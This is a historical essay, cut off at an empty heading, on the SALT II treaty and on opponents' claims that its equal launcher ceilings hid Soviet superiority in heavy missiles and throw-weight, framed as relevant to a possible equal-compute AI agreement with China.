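# The charge that SALT II conceded Soviet strategic superiority, and its bearing on an equal-compute deal with China

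## What SALT II limited and why equality was disputed

The SALT II treaty set equal limits on the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, but its American opponents charged that it conceded strategic superiority to the Soviets. They argued that equal numbers of missiles and bombers hid a Soviet lead in large missiles that would leave the United States open to coercion.

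SALT II came out of the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which lasted six and a half years. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group launched in November 1976, led the opposition to it. Its argument is still relevant because in principle it applies to any agreement that sets the same limit for two rivals, including a deal that gave the United States and China equal limits on the computing power they use for AI.

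### The weapons and the unit of account

The talks dealt with weapons that could strike one superpower's homeland from the other's, or from the sea. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were launched from land, in this period usually from hardened underground silos. The treaty (full text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) counted a land-based ballistic missile as an ICBM if its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the Soviet mainland. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are carried at sea, where an attacker has far more trouble finding them. Heavy bombers, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, take hours to arrive but can be called back.

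Negotiators counted launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine tubes, and counted each bomber as one. They did this because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

Counting launchers worked tolerably well while every missile carried one warhead. By the early 1970s the United States was deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which are several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. The Soviet Union followed. A silo still counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or ten.

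The number and power of the warheads a missile can carry depend on its throw-weight, the useful weight it can send to the target. The treaty defined this as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any devices for getting past missile defences. Soviet missiles generally had much more throw-weight than American ones.

Accuracy also matters. Engineers measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of a missile's warheads land. It matters more against silos than cities, because a silo can survive unless the warhead is very powerful or lands very close. The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, shows that defence officials in 1972 already expected better guidance to remove the need for powerful warheads, and eventually for large throw-weight too. In the meantime, they worried about big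 missiles with good guidance, because each could carry many warheads capable of destroying a silo.

A counterforce attack targets the other side's weapons instead of its cities. MIRVs made such an attack look advantageous for whoever struck first. According to the official history, a couple of hundred large, accurate, MIRVed Soviet missiles could destroy the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. With ten warheads each, 200 missiles would carry 2,000, nearly two for each of the 1,054 American silos, and the attacker would still have the rest of its force.

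### Unequal ceilings, then equal ones

Equality became a political demand because the first agreement lacked it. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed two accords, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years at different levels for each country. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 ICBM silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on 44 submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62.

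The starting levels at sea were 656 American tubes and 740 Soviet ones. Each side could exceed its level only by giving up older launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), so adding 950 to 1,618 overstates the Soviet allowance. At the starting levels, the United States had 1,710 missile launchers and the Soviet Union 2,358, a Soviet lead of about 38 per cent.

The Nixon administration could accept that gap because the agreement left out most American strengths. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* points out that the agreement covered neither bombers nor the "forward-based" American nuclear forces stationed within reach of Soviet territory, and that the United States led in both. The agreement also did not limit warheads, where MIRVs had given the Americans a clear lead.

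Critics were not persuaded. That same summer William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation to the talks, made an early version of the later charge. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972), he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Interim Agreement plainly allowed Soviet superiority in offensive forces. He anticipated the reply that the agreement merely recognised an existing balance, and argued that a formal vote went much further, "codifying it as the law of the land", and would lead other governments to adjust their foreign policies. He also pointed out that the two countries had about the same number of ICBM launchers when the talks opened in November 1969, and that a freeze then would have kept some American advantage. By 1972 the United States was agreeing to a Soviet force of more than 1,600.

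The administration answered that things would be worse without an agreement, and projected 1,000 more Soviet ICBMs over the next five years. Van Cleave found this suspicious because officials had repeatedly predicted that Soviet construction would level off. But the projection was more plausible than he suggested. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 ICBMs a year, which is the same rate. He argued more convincingly that the comparison assumed the United States would not respond, and that the larger danger was improvements to existing Soviet missiles, which the agreement permitted.

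Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington who was liberal on domestic questions and deeply sceptical of détente, presided over most of that hearing. He attached an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement rather than trying to defeat the agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted the amendment on 14 September 1972 by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

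The debate that day, in the Congressional Record (1972), already contains most of the later arguments over SALT II. Senator J. William Fulbright offered a substitute that called for "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking account of quality as well as quantity. He conceded that the Soviet Union had more ICBMs, but said the United States had more strategic weapons in total and could deliver more destruction. He argued that if each side had enough to deter the other, matching every category was pointless and would damage the next round of talks. Jackson replied that the American lead in MIRV warheads was temporary, because nothing in the agreement stopped the Soviet Union from building its own, whereas a treaty would make the Soviet lead in launchers and throw-weight permanent. He also objected to counting "qualitative" factors because the United States could not check how many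 warheads a Soviet missile carried or how accurate it was.

Events bore Jackson out on the first point, as by June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 752 launchers for MIRVed missiles. But his own standard kept shifting. Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects the senator's explanations from the debates of August and September 1972. On 3 August Jackson wanted the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. Eight days later he wanted equal numbers of launchers "taking into account of throw-weight", and by 7 September he had added intercontinental bombers. Krepon thinks the vagueness was useful to Jackson, who could later judge whether a treaty had met the test. The text of the amendment does not mention throw-weight, so a treaty with equal ceilings could satisfy its wording and still fail the test as Jackson had explained it.

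Officials in the executive branch had the same disagreement. According to the official history, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked at a Pentagon breakfast in August 1974 whether the United States might let the Soviet Union have more launchers in total if the Americans could have more MIRVed ones. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, dismissed the idea because he saw little value in a lead in MIRVs if the missiles lacked the accuracy and throw-weight to destroy silos. He cited the American Poseidon submarine missile as an example. Schlesinger wanted rough equality in throw-weight, which he called "essential equivalence". The Carter administration later used the phrase more loosely, for a balance in which each side's advantages offset the other's.

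Gerald Ford secured equal limits on delivery vehicles but not equal throw-weight. He met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974. The *Aide-Mémoire* that Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador on 10 December, published by the Office of the Historian, records the terms. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, for the first time including heavy bombers, and 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs. Within these totals each country could choose its own mix, except that neither could build new ICBM silos. The arrangement would run to the end of 1985. Ford also kept American forward-based forces out of the count, though the Soviets had long wanted them included.

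When Ford announced the figures at a press conference, a reporter asked how he could speak of a cap on the arms race when nothing limited throw-weight or the number of warheads on each missile (White House, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States*, 1974). Ford admitted that the Soviet Union had the heavier throw-weight. He said that the American military had chosen smaller and more accurate missiles years before, and that the United States was free to build larger ones if Congress paid for them. His answer was fair as far as it went, since much of the disparity came from American design choices. But the agreement would not equalize throw-weight, so equality would have to come from an American build-up.

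### The terms of 1979

SALT II kept the Vladivostok framework but tightened its limits. The overall ceiling would fall from 2,400 to 2,250, and the treaty added two further limits within the one on MIRVs. The ceilings are nested, so a MIRVed ICBM launcher counts against all four. The table lists the ceilings beside the forces each government declared on the day of signature.

| Ceiling for each side | What counted towards it | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
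|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981 | ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers, long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and SLBMs, MIRVed ballistic missiles on aircraft, heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | As above, without the bombers | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 608 |

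The limit in the top row favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers by the end of 1981 to reach 2,250, and the United States only 33. The American total also included mothballed bombers, which the treaty counted along with working ones.

The lower rows left both countries room to grow. The Soviet Union could add 212 MIRVed ICBMs before it reached 820. The two forces also differed in composition, which the totals don't show. About four-fifths of the Soviet MIRVed launchers were ICBM silos, compared with just over half of the American ones, and ICBMs were the missiles best suited to counterforce. The treaty also allowed the United States no modern counterpart to the heaviest Soviet missiles.

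The treaty limited how many warheads each missile could carry, but not the total number of warheads or total throw-weight. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had already carried in flight tests. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, with at most ten warheads. Submarine-launched missiles could carry at most fourteen.

Counting by launcher also favored American forces. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead, and under SALT II a bomber full of them counted once. The treaty allowed an average of up to 28 long-range cruise missiles per bomber. Its ceiling of 1,320 covered both MIRVed missiles and these bombers, so a country with the full allowance of 1,200 MIRVed missiles could still have 120 of the bombers, carrying up to 3,360 cruise missiles. This advantage was still mostly potential in June 1979,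 when the United States declared only three such bombers.

Critics, for their part, objected that the treaty's totals left out the Backfire, a Soviet bomber. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the aircraft was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it the ability to strike the United States. He also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

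A protocol covered weapons on which the two governments could agree only temporarily. Until 31 December 1981, neither side could deploy mobile ICBM launchers or test missiles from them, or deploy cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on land or at sea. The protocol also barred long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft. After it lapsed, mobile ICBMs would be legal but would count towards the main ceilings, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

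The treaty was to last until 31 December 1985. Either country could leave earlier on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Ratification in the United States required the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 could block it if all 100 voted. This gave a minority of senators, and the experts who advised them, great influence over what counted as equality.

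### Equal launchers and equal capability

SALT II met the plain reading of Jackson's amendment, since every ceiling in the table was the same for both countries. The dispute was over whether equal numbers of launchers amounted to equal military capability. *SALT II*, a briefing from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes the premises on each side. Supporters thought the two forces were already essentially equal in power, so a marginal disparity in one component was unimportant. Even a seemingly marginal disparity mattered to opponents, who thought American forces were becoming inferior.

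More data on launchers could not settle the dispute over equality, because capability depends on the task. American submarines were largely sufficient to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. Analysts on the National Security Council staff had argued in 1972 that the balance would stay stable even if Soviet missiles became able to destroy all the Minuteman missiles, which made up most of the American ICBM force, because Polaris and Poseidon submarines would survive to strike back. Officials around the secretary of defense also wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet missiles still in their silos after a Soviet first strike, to limit further damage to the United States. Submarine missiles of the time were too inaccurate for that, however many survived.

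## How the Committee on the Present Danger built its case

James Schlesinger and other officials had pressed within the government for equal throw-weight. The Committee on the Present Danger made much the same argument in public. Its founders had held senior posts in the departments they now criticised.

### A bipartisan body of former officials

Paul Nitze and Eugene Rostow were the committee's leading founders. Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, had helped negotiate SALT I. Rostow, a former under secretary of state, taught law at Yale. Both were Democrats who thought their party had become too timid after Vietnam. Rostow told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he and his allies had first worked through the Coalition for a Democratic Majority, a group within the party, and "weren't getting anywhere". He came to believe that only a bipartisan committee could restore the agreement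 on resisting Soviet expansion that had lasted from Truman's presidency to the Vietnam War. According to Powerbase's *Committee on the Present Danger*, 13 of the 18 members of the coalition's foreign policy task force eventually joined the new committee.

The committee's prominent Democrats also made it harder for a Democratic president to dismiss. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, points out that Republicans could cite Nitze as proof that Jimmy Carter was abandoning the principles of Truman's party.

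Rostow chaired the organising lunch at Washington's Metropolitan Club on 12 March 1976. Nitze, Lane Kirkland of the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the Republican foreign policy adviser Richard Allen attended. The committee held its official founding meeting on 19 October and announced itself on 11 November, nine days after Carter beat Gerald Ford. *The Nitze Scenario* attributes Nitze's attacks on Carter partly to spite, because Carter gave him no job. Spite may explain some of his later tone, but it can't explain why the committee was founded, because he and Rostow were planning it before Carter had won the Democratic nomination.

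The committee took its name from an earlier group that had campaigned in 1950 and 1951 for a large military build-up. Nitze had recommended that build-up in NSC-68, a secret government paper, according to the International Relations Center's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989). The two committees had no organisational connection.

The Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records* describes how the new committee worked. People joined by invitation only, and most members were public figures. Charles Tyroler II ran its daily business, as he had done for a citizens' committee that supported the Vietnam War. The committee published pamphlets, press releases and position papers, and its members testified before Congress. The Online Archive of California lists a dozen meetings in 1977. It was a private organisation, and when it closed in 1992 its papers, including its financial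 records, went to the Hoover Institution.

### From a warning to a ranking

The founding statement of 1976 predicted that American alliances would weaken and that the country could find itself "isolated in a hostile world", under pressure from a Soviet Union with "an overwhelming preponderance of power". Rostow (1978) quoted the passage to the Senate Budget Committee on 1 March 1978, when he argued that Carter's defence budget was too small. He added that the Soviet Union already led in many important categories of military strength and that the budget would let the lead grow.

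Rostow named four bad developments since SALT I. The Soviets were putting MIRVs on missiles with more throw-weight than American ones, had made some of their ICBMs mobile, and were making progress with anti-satellite weapons and civil defence. He compared the mood in Washington to that of the 1930s and warned against waiting for "a new Pearl Harbor".

All four were Soviet gains, and a list of one side's gains cannot show who is ahead. The United States had been building too. Paul Warnke, Carter's first arms control director, told Walter Pincus in May 1979 that the country had added about three warheads a day since SALT I and that its lead in warheads had grown.

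In October 1978 the committee published a pamphlet called *Is America Becoming Number 2?* The title turned a dispute about throw-weight and silos into a ranking anyone could follow, but "becoming" kept it a forecast. Nitze was equally careful in a Chicago speech that December, saying that after a Soviet first strike in the 1980s the surviving American forces would be "strategically out-matched". By July 1979 he was less cautious, and in a California speech he dismissed essential equivalence as a sham. In the 1979 broadcast *The United States and SALT*, an opponent of the treaty said flatly that it "only appears to be equal".

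### Team B

A secret exercise, in which Nitze also took part, gave the warnings more weight. Every year the intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed these estimates had been too low. Its chairman, George Anderson, asked Ford in August 1975 to authorise a competing analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, delayed the request by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate then in preparation. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

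The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) gives the fullest account of what followed. Bush's office set up three outside panels, and members of the advisory board helped choose the panelists. Two panels dealt with technical questions, including missile accuracy. The third dealt with Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

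Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. Its members included William Van Cleave, who had told the Senate in 1972 that SALT I allowed Soviet superiority. The CIA memorandum *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes hoped to recruit Nitze. Nitze joined the advisory group alongside Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

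The panel said in its report, released as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. Their task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than officially estimated. They had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little.

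Team B worked from the same data as the government's analysts but weighed it differently. It argued that the agencies relied too heavily on "hard" data, collected by technical means, and neglected "soft" evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about strategy. In its view, the agencies had instead relied on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place. Team B concluded that the Soviet leadership sought global dominance and "effective strategic superiority", and seemed to believe that it could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

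But the report did not compare the two countries' forces. Pipes and his colleagues said they had considered American capabilities only to give perspective, and had not tried to judge whether the Soviet Union would succeed. So even if they were right about what Soviet leaders wanted, they had not shown that the United States was inferior or would become so.

Bush and Leo Cherne, who had replaced Anderson at the advisory board, had ordered that the exercise be kept out of the newspapers. Details leaked anyway, most notably in the *New York Times* on 26 December 1976, less than a month before Carter took office. One article claimed that the panel had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". The Senate committee found that claim wrong, and never established who had leaked the details.

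The senators thought outside review was a good idea and the two technical panels had been useful. They were much more critical of the panel on Soviet objectives, concluding that its membership had "predetermined" the outcome. They also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents. But they did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union.

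Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, replied that the estimates deserved the criticism because they had forecast that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American missile force, then that it would not exceed it by much, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, defended the choice of members, arguing that if the aim was to learn why the official estimates had gone wrong, it made sense to ask people who had doubted them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the panel's warning about mirror-imaging.

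Wallop had a good point about numbers, since the agencies had repeatedly expected Soviet construction to level off. But those underestimates were only weak evidence of why the Soviets were building missiles. A panel assembled to argue for one reading of Soviet motives could not say which reading was more likely. This mattered less while the argument stayed secret and the government's analysts could answer it. The leak gave the public a garbled version of one side's case, as though it were a discovery. In February 1978 Moynihan wrote with approval that the panel's view had gone "from heresy to respectability".

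### The meeting at Plains

Nitze had already tried to persuade Carter in private. On 26 July 1976 Carter, by then the Democratic nominee, met a group of defence advisers at his mother's house in Plains, Georgia. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* lists Nitze, Warnke, Harold Brown and Cyrus Vance among them. Brown became Carter's secretary of defense and Vance his secretary of state.

Vance opened by saying everyone present agreed that the two countries' strategic forces were roughly equivalent. They differed over where the trends were leading. Warnke thought the position was "not too bad" and that a permanent SALT agreement was the best way to keep it from getting worse. Nitze told Carter the trends were extremely negative. Citing a recent study, he said that by the mid-1980s American forces retaliating after a Soviet first strike could kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population,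 while the Soviet Union could kill a much larger share of Americans.

Vance, Brown and others objected that Nitze was describing a worst case that rested on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. James Woolsey, who had served under Nitze on the SALT delegation, took Nitze's side, but the two were outnumbered. Carter asked Nitze for a paper on arms control. Nitze delivered it to the home of a campaign aide in September, but Carter never received it. Brown later recalled that he had suggested Nitze for a senior Pentagon post and that Carter had refused, citing the meeting at Plains.

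If Vance described the group correctly, Nitze himself accepted in July 1976 that American and Soviet strategic forces were roughly equal. His case for American inferiority was a projection about ten years ahead, and it depended on the assumptions his colleagues disputed.

### The fight over Warnke

In February 1977 Carter nominated Warnke to be director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief SALT negotiator. An unsigned memorandum attacking Warnke's views was already circulating in Washington. At the hearings, printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Warnke Nomination* (1977), Senator Frank Church traced it to the Coalition for a Democratic Majority. John Danforth, a Republican from Missouri, said the Senate was "voting for a philosophy even more than for an individual", because its decision would foreshadow how it would treat the treaty Warnke negotiated. He asked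 the committee to invite Nitze.

Nitze testified on 9 February. The Committee on the Present Danger opposed the nomination, but he said he was speaking only for himself. *The Nitze Scenario* describes his first appearance as neutral and uneventful, which is hard to reconcile with the transcript. Nitze said Warnke should have neither post and doubted that he was being honest about his views. He called Warnke's opposition to building weapons as bargaining chips "absolutely asinine". In later testimony he seemed to say that he was a better American than Warnke, though he afterwards claimed to have misheard the question.

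The disagreement between Nitze and Warnke over the meaning of "superiority" mattered more for SALT II than the insult did, though it drew less attention. Warnke had told the senators that the United States should not concede superiority to the Soviet Union. Nitze suspected him of using an odd definition, under which a country is superior only if it can destroy nearly all of its rival's retaliatory forces and shoot down the rest. Neither country had been superior in that sense for years. Nitze wanted to use the ordinary meaning. He said that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders knew a nuclear war would severely damage their country but would damage the Soviet Union far more, and this let them act with confidence.

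Nitze's suspicion was fair, since Warnke gave Pincus a very similar definition two years later. The Soviet lead in large missiles could not amount to superiority under that definition while American submarines survived, but it could under Nitze's if the Soviet Union would come out of a war in better shape than the United States. Much of the later argument about whether SALT II conceded superiority depended on which definition people used, and counting weapons could not settle that choice.

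On 9 March 1977, the Senate confirmed Warnke as negotiator by 58 votes to 40 (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*) and as agency director by 70 to 29 (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 42*). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Warnke Nomination* (1977) credits Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, with rounding up a majority so early that most opponents were resigned to losing.

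Warnke's opponents lost both votes, but 40 senators had opposed the man who was to negotiate the treaty, and 34 votes could block it in a full Senate. Although some of the 40 might still have accepted a good treaty, the administration now knew that it would have to win over senators who distrusted its negotiator. Warnke left the government in the autumn of 1978, before the treaty was finished.

### The White House meeting and the secret numbers

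A week after the vote, Nitze wrote to Carter that cutting the number of launchers would make nuclear war more likely unless the treaty also cut Soviet throw-weight. Carter did not reply, but on 4 August 1977 he received Nitze, Rostow and other members of the committee at the White House. Carter wrote in his diary that it was "an unpleasant meeting", at which the visitors insinuated that the country was "on the verge of catastrophe, inferior to the Soviets". He had asked for advice that allowed for at least the possibility that the Soviet Union wanted permanent peace.

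Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, met Nitze again later that month, together with Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral. Nitze argued that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties was a distinctly different outcome from one with the figures reversed, and that the United States would act differently in each case. Brown told Carter that he disagreed, because he found it hard to distinguish between catastrophes on that scale and considered the estimates immensely uncertain. Nitze also wanted to know which side would have more nuclear forces left after a long series of exchanges, because he thought the side with a significant advantage could coerce the other for years. The four men agreed to run that calculation separately and compare results.

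Nitze could get such an agreement, unlike most private critics of a president, because he still had the security clearances he needed for contract work with the CIA and the Defense Department. In November 1978 Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, invited him to a discussion of verification at which every guest was cleared for highly classified intelligence.

The clearances also helped the committee make its case in public. Zumwalt, who said he shared Nitze's views, had told Carter's campaign in 1976 that Carter would recognise Soviet superiority once he had "full access to the facts". In September 1979 Nitze wrote to Church, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, that a Soviet first strike would destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs and half the bombers. He added that Zumwalt and General Edward Rowny had assured him this estimate was consistent with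 what they had learned from classified war plans and studies, a claim Church could not easily check.

But Brown had at least as much access to secret material as Nitze, and he testified that the two sides were essentially equivalent. Carter had now seen the material too, and still did not share Zumwalt's view. Secrecy therefore cannot have been the main reason for the disagreement. The assumptions disputed at Plains explain it better, and senators could have examined those without a clearance. Because the calculations were secret, however, it was tempting to decide by reputation, and the committee had many former officials with impressive reputations.

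### The administration's view, and the harder-line campaigners

Carter's officials found the committee exasperating but took it seriously. Brown told Carter in July 1977 that he had ended production of the Minuteman III missile, and pointed out that "even" Nitze's committee was looking ahead to other weapons. In June 1979, Vance told Nitze that he was one of the few opponents who understood the treaty. Some journalists were harsher. *The Brooding Hawks*, a newspaper column about the Warnke hearings, called the committee the symbol of a "military-intellectual complex".

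Warnke had more reason than most to resent the Committee, but he told Pincus that it contained "some thoughtful people" who were genuinely concerned about the strategic balance. He thought they wanted to regain American superiority, which he considered impossible, and that they focused on Soviet throw-weight and neglected the rest of the balance.

Warnke put the Coalition for Peace Through Strength in a different category. In April 1979 it had opposed SALT II and any extension of SALT I, and had called for repudiating the ABM Treaty. He concluded that the men who issued its statement, including Admiral Thomas Moorer and Generals Daniel Graham and George Keegan, were "basically opposed to arms control". The two camps overlapped, since Graham had been a member of Team B and Keegan had briefed it.

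Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, made the case to a popular audience. In her column *A Book People Don't Want to Read*, she recommended a 600-page comparison of American and Soviet forces by John Collins of the Congressional Research Service, which she described as "all bad news". She also recalled a congressman's 1970 warning that disarmament had left America "Hell-bent on national suicide". Her column shows that campaigners outside the committee could also draw on official comparisons without access to secrets.

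Nitze's own proposals support Warnke's distinction. At the nomination hearing he made a serious arms control proposal, that both countries scrap all their existing ICBMs and build up to 5,000 small ones each, with too little throw-weight to carry MIRVs. An attacker would then gain nothing by striking first, even with perfect accuracy. But Nitze told the senators that he had already discussed the idea with the Russians, who had refused to give up their largest missile, the SS-18.

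## Heavy missiles and the claim that equal launcher numbers hid inequality

The SS-18 was the critics' best evidence, because the treaty did leave the two countries unequal in missiles of this size. The Soviet Union could keep about 308 SS-18 launchers. The United States had no modern missile that large and could not deploy one while the treaty lasted.

### The rule on heavy missiles

The treaty defined a heavy ICBM as one with more launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either country had deployed when they signed, and gave no figure in tonnes. That light missile was the Soviet SS-19, according to an understanding attached to the treaty and reproduced by the American Presidency Project. The two governments took years to settle the definition. In November 1975 American officials still listed it as unresolved, in a paper filed with the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's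 *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975).

Other articles froze the number of heavy missiles. Neither side could build additional ICBM silos, convert the silos of light missiles to take heavy ones, or put heavy missiles on mobile launchers. The ban on conversion also covered silos for missiles deployed before 1964, such as the 54 American Titan IIs. Each country could introduce only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light, and neither could deploy a missile bigger than the SS-18.

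These rules were worded identically for both countries, but they froze what each side already had, and in 1979 only the Soviet Union had modern heavy missiles. The figure of 308 launchers is calculated from the terms of START, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, and does not appear in SALT II. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union agreed under START to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, or 154 in total, which would leave it with another 154.

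The United States gave up little that it wanted, because its military had preferred smaller missiles for years and the MX, the new missile it was designing, counted as light. The Soviet Union would have had to give up much more. Paul Warnke told Pincus that Soviet leaders could claim an edge only in large ICBMs. He did not expect them to scrap the SS-18 while the United States kept long-range cruise missiles for its bombers.

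### Ten warheads on each SS-18

According to *The Nitze Scenario*, an SS-18 weighed over 200 tons at launch and was about 33 metres long, while a Minuteman III was about 18 metres long. The chapter gives the Minuteman III's weight as 78 tons, evidently a slip for 78,000 pounds, or about 35 tonnes. The gap in throw-weight was even wider, with roughly eight tonnes for the SS-18 and one for the Minuteman III. At those figures, 308 SS-18s could deliver about 2,500 tonnes, more than twice as much as all 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

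The gap in warheads was smaller. The treaty capped each missile at the number of warheads it had already been flight-tested with, which was ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19 and four for the smaller SS-17. The Minuteman III had been tested with seven, but the United States had never deployed it with more than three and promised not to.

Two other rules made the limit harder to evade. The Soviet Union could not fit a missile with lighter re-entry vehicles than those already tested on it, so it could not shrink the warheads to make room for more. A missile in a test also could not make more release manoeuvres than its permitted number of warheads, so engineers could not rehearse an eleventh release with an empty slot.

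Warnke thought people underrated this concession. He said the SS-18 could carry 30 to 40 warheads, and that the main military use of greater throw-weight was to put more warheads on each missile. On his figures, 308 missiles could have carried between 9,240 and 12,320 warheads, and the treaty limited them to 3,080.

Cyrus Vance made the same point to Nitze on 5 June 1979. Nitze was unimpressed because he thought the Soviets probably would not load so many warheads before the treaty expired at the end of 1985, with or without a limit. If he was right, the limit made little difference during those years. But his forecast also weakened the complaint about Soviet throw-weight, because much of the SS-18's lifting power would not have been used for extra warheads. The complaint then depended on ten warheads per missile being dangerous enough on their own.

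### From throw-weight to a first strike

The critics thought ten warheads per heavy missile were enough to threaten American silos. A designer can use a missile's throw-weight to carry many warheads, which can attack more silos, or fewer, larger ones, which can miss by more and still destroy a silo. Either choice gives the country that fires first more to gain from a counterforce attack.

Nitze made this argument to the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations in December 1978. He said that for the previous fifteen years an attacker would have had to use more ICBMs than it destroyed, but that by the 1980s the Soviet Union might be able to destroy 90 per cent of American ICBMs with a third of its MIRVed ones. The treaty allowed 820 MIRVed ICBMs, so a third would be about 273 missiles against 1,054 American silos. Whether they could have destroyed 90 per cent of those silos depends on their accuracy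 and reliability, which the next section examines.

Edward Rowny, a retired lieutenant general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, made the argument with more authority than most. He said in a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history that he was the only original member of the negotiating team still there at the end. He then opposed the treaty, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 12 July 1979 that it would not meaningfully slow the Soviet build-up and that the United States would for the first time be unable to maintain parity. The Heritage Foundation's briefing also quotes his view that the Soviets needed the treaty more than the Americans did, and that it was "not too late" to negotiate an even-handed one.

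Rowny said in the oral history that the Soviet Union led by about 3.5 to 1 in throw-weight and 3 to 1 in ICBM warheads, with some 6,000 against 2,000. He added that a missile with more throw-weight could be more accurate because it could carry better gyroscopes and guidance equipment. He said American officials had once thought the number of Soviet warheads unimportant because American missiles were more accurate, but that the number mattered a great deal once the Soviets had caught up in accuracy.

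Rowny's figure of 6,000 Soviet ICBM warheads is too high for June 1979. The Soviet Union then declared 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs and 790 for single-warhead ones. Even if 308 of the MIRVed missiles had been SS-18s with ten warheads each and the other 300 had been SS-19s with six, the total would have been 5,670. The figure better describes where the Soviet force was heading. His American figure was about right, since 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 504 single-warhead missiles make 2,154.

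The critics' focus on the SS-18 also made heavy missiles look more decisive than they were. If the Soviet Union had used its full allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, with 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, they would have carried 6,152 warheads. If the treaty had banned heavy missiles and the Soviets had replaced the SS-18s with SS-19s, the total would have fallen by only a fifth, to 4,920, which was still more than four for every American silo. It might not have fallen at all, because the treaty allowed each side to build one new light ICBM, which could also carry ten warheads.

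Some supporters of arms control concluded that the treaty should have cut all MIRVed ICBMs. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty was "something for nothing" but restricted weapons "only too late". He urged hawks and doves to join in demanding such cuts in the next round of talks (Federation of American Scientists, *Foreign Relations Committee Urged to Shrink SALT II*, 1979).

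### 820 against 550

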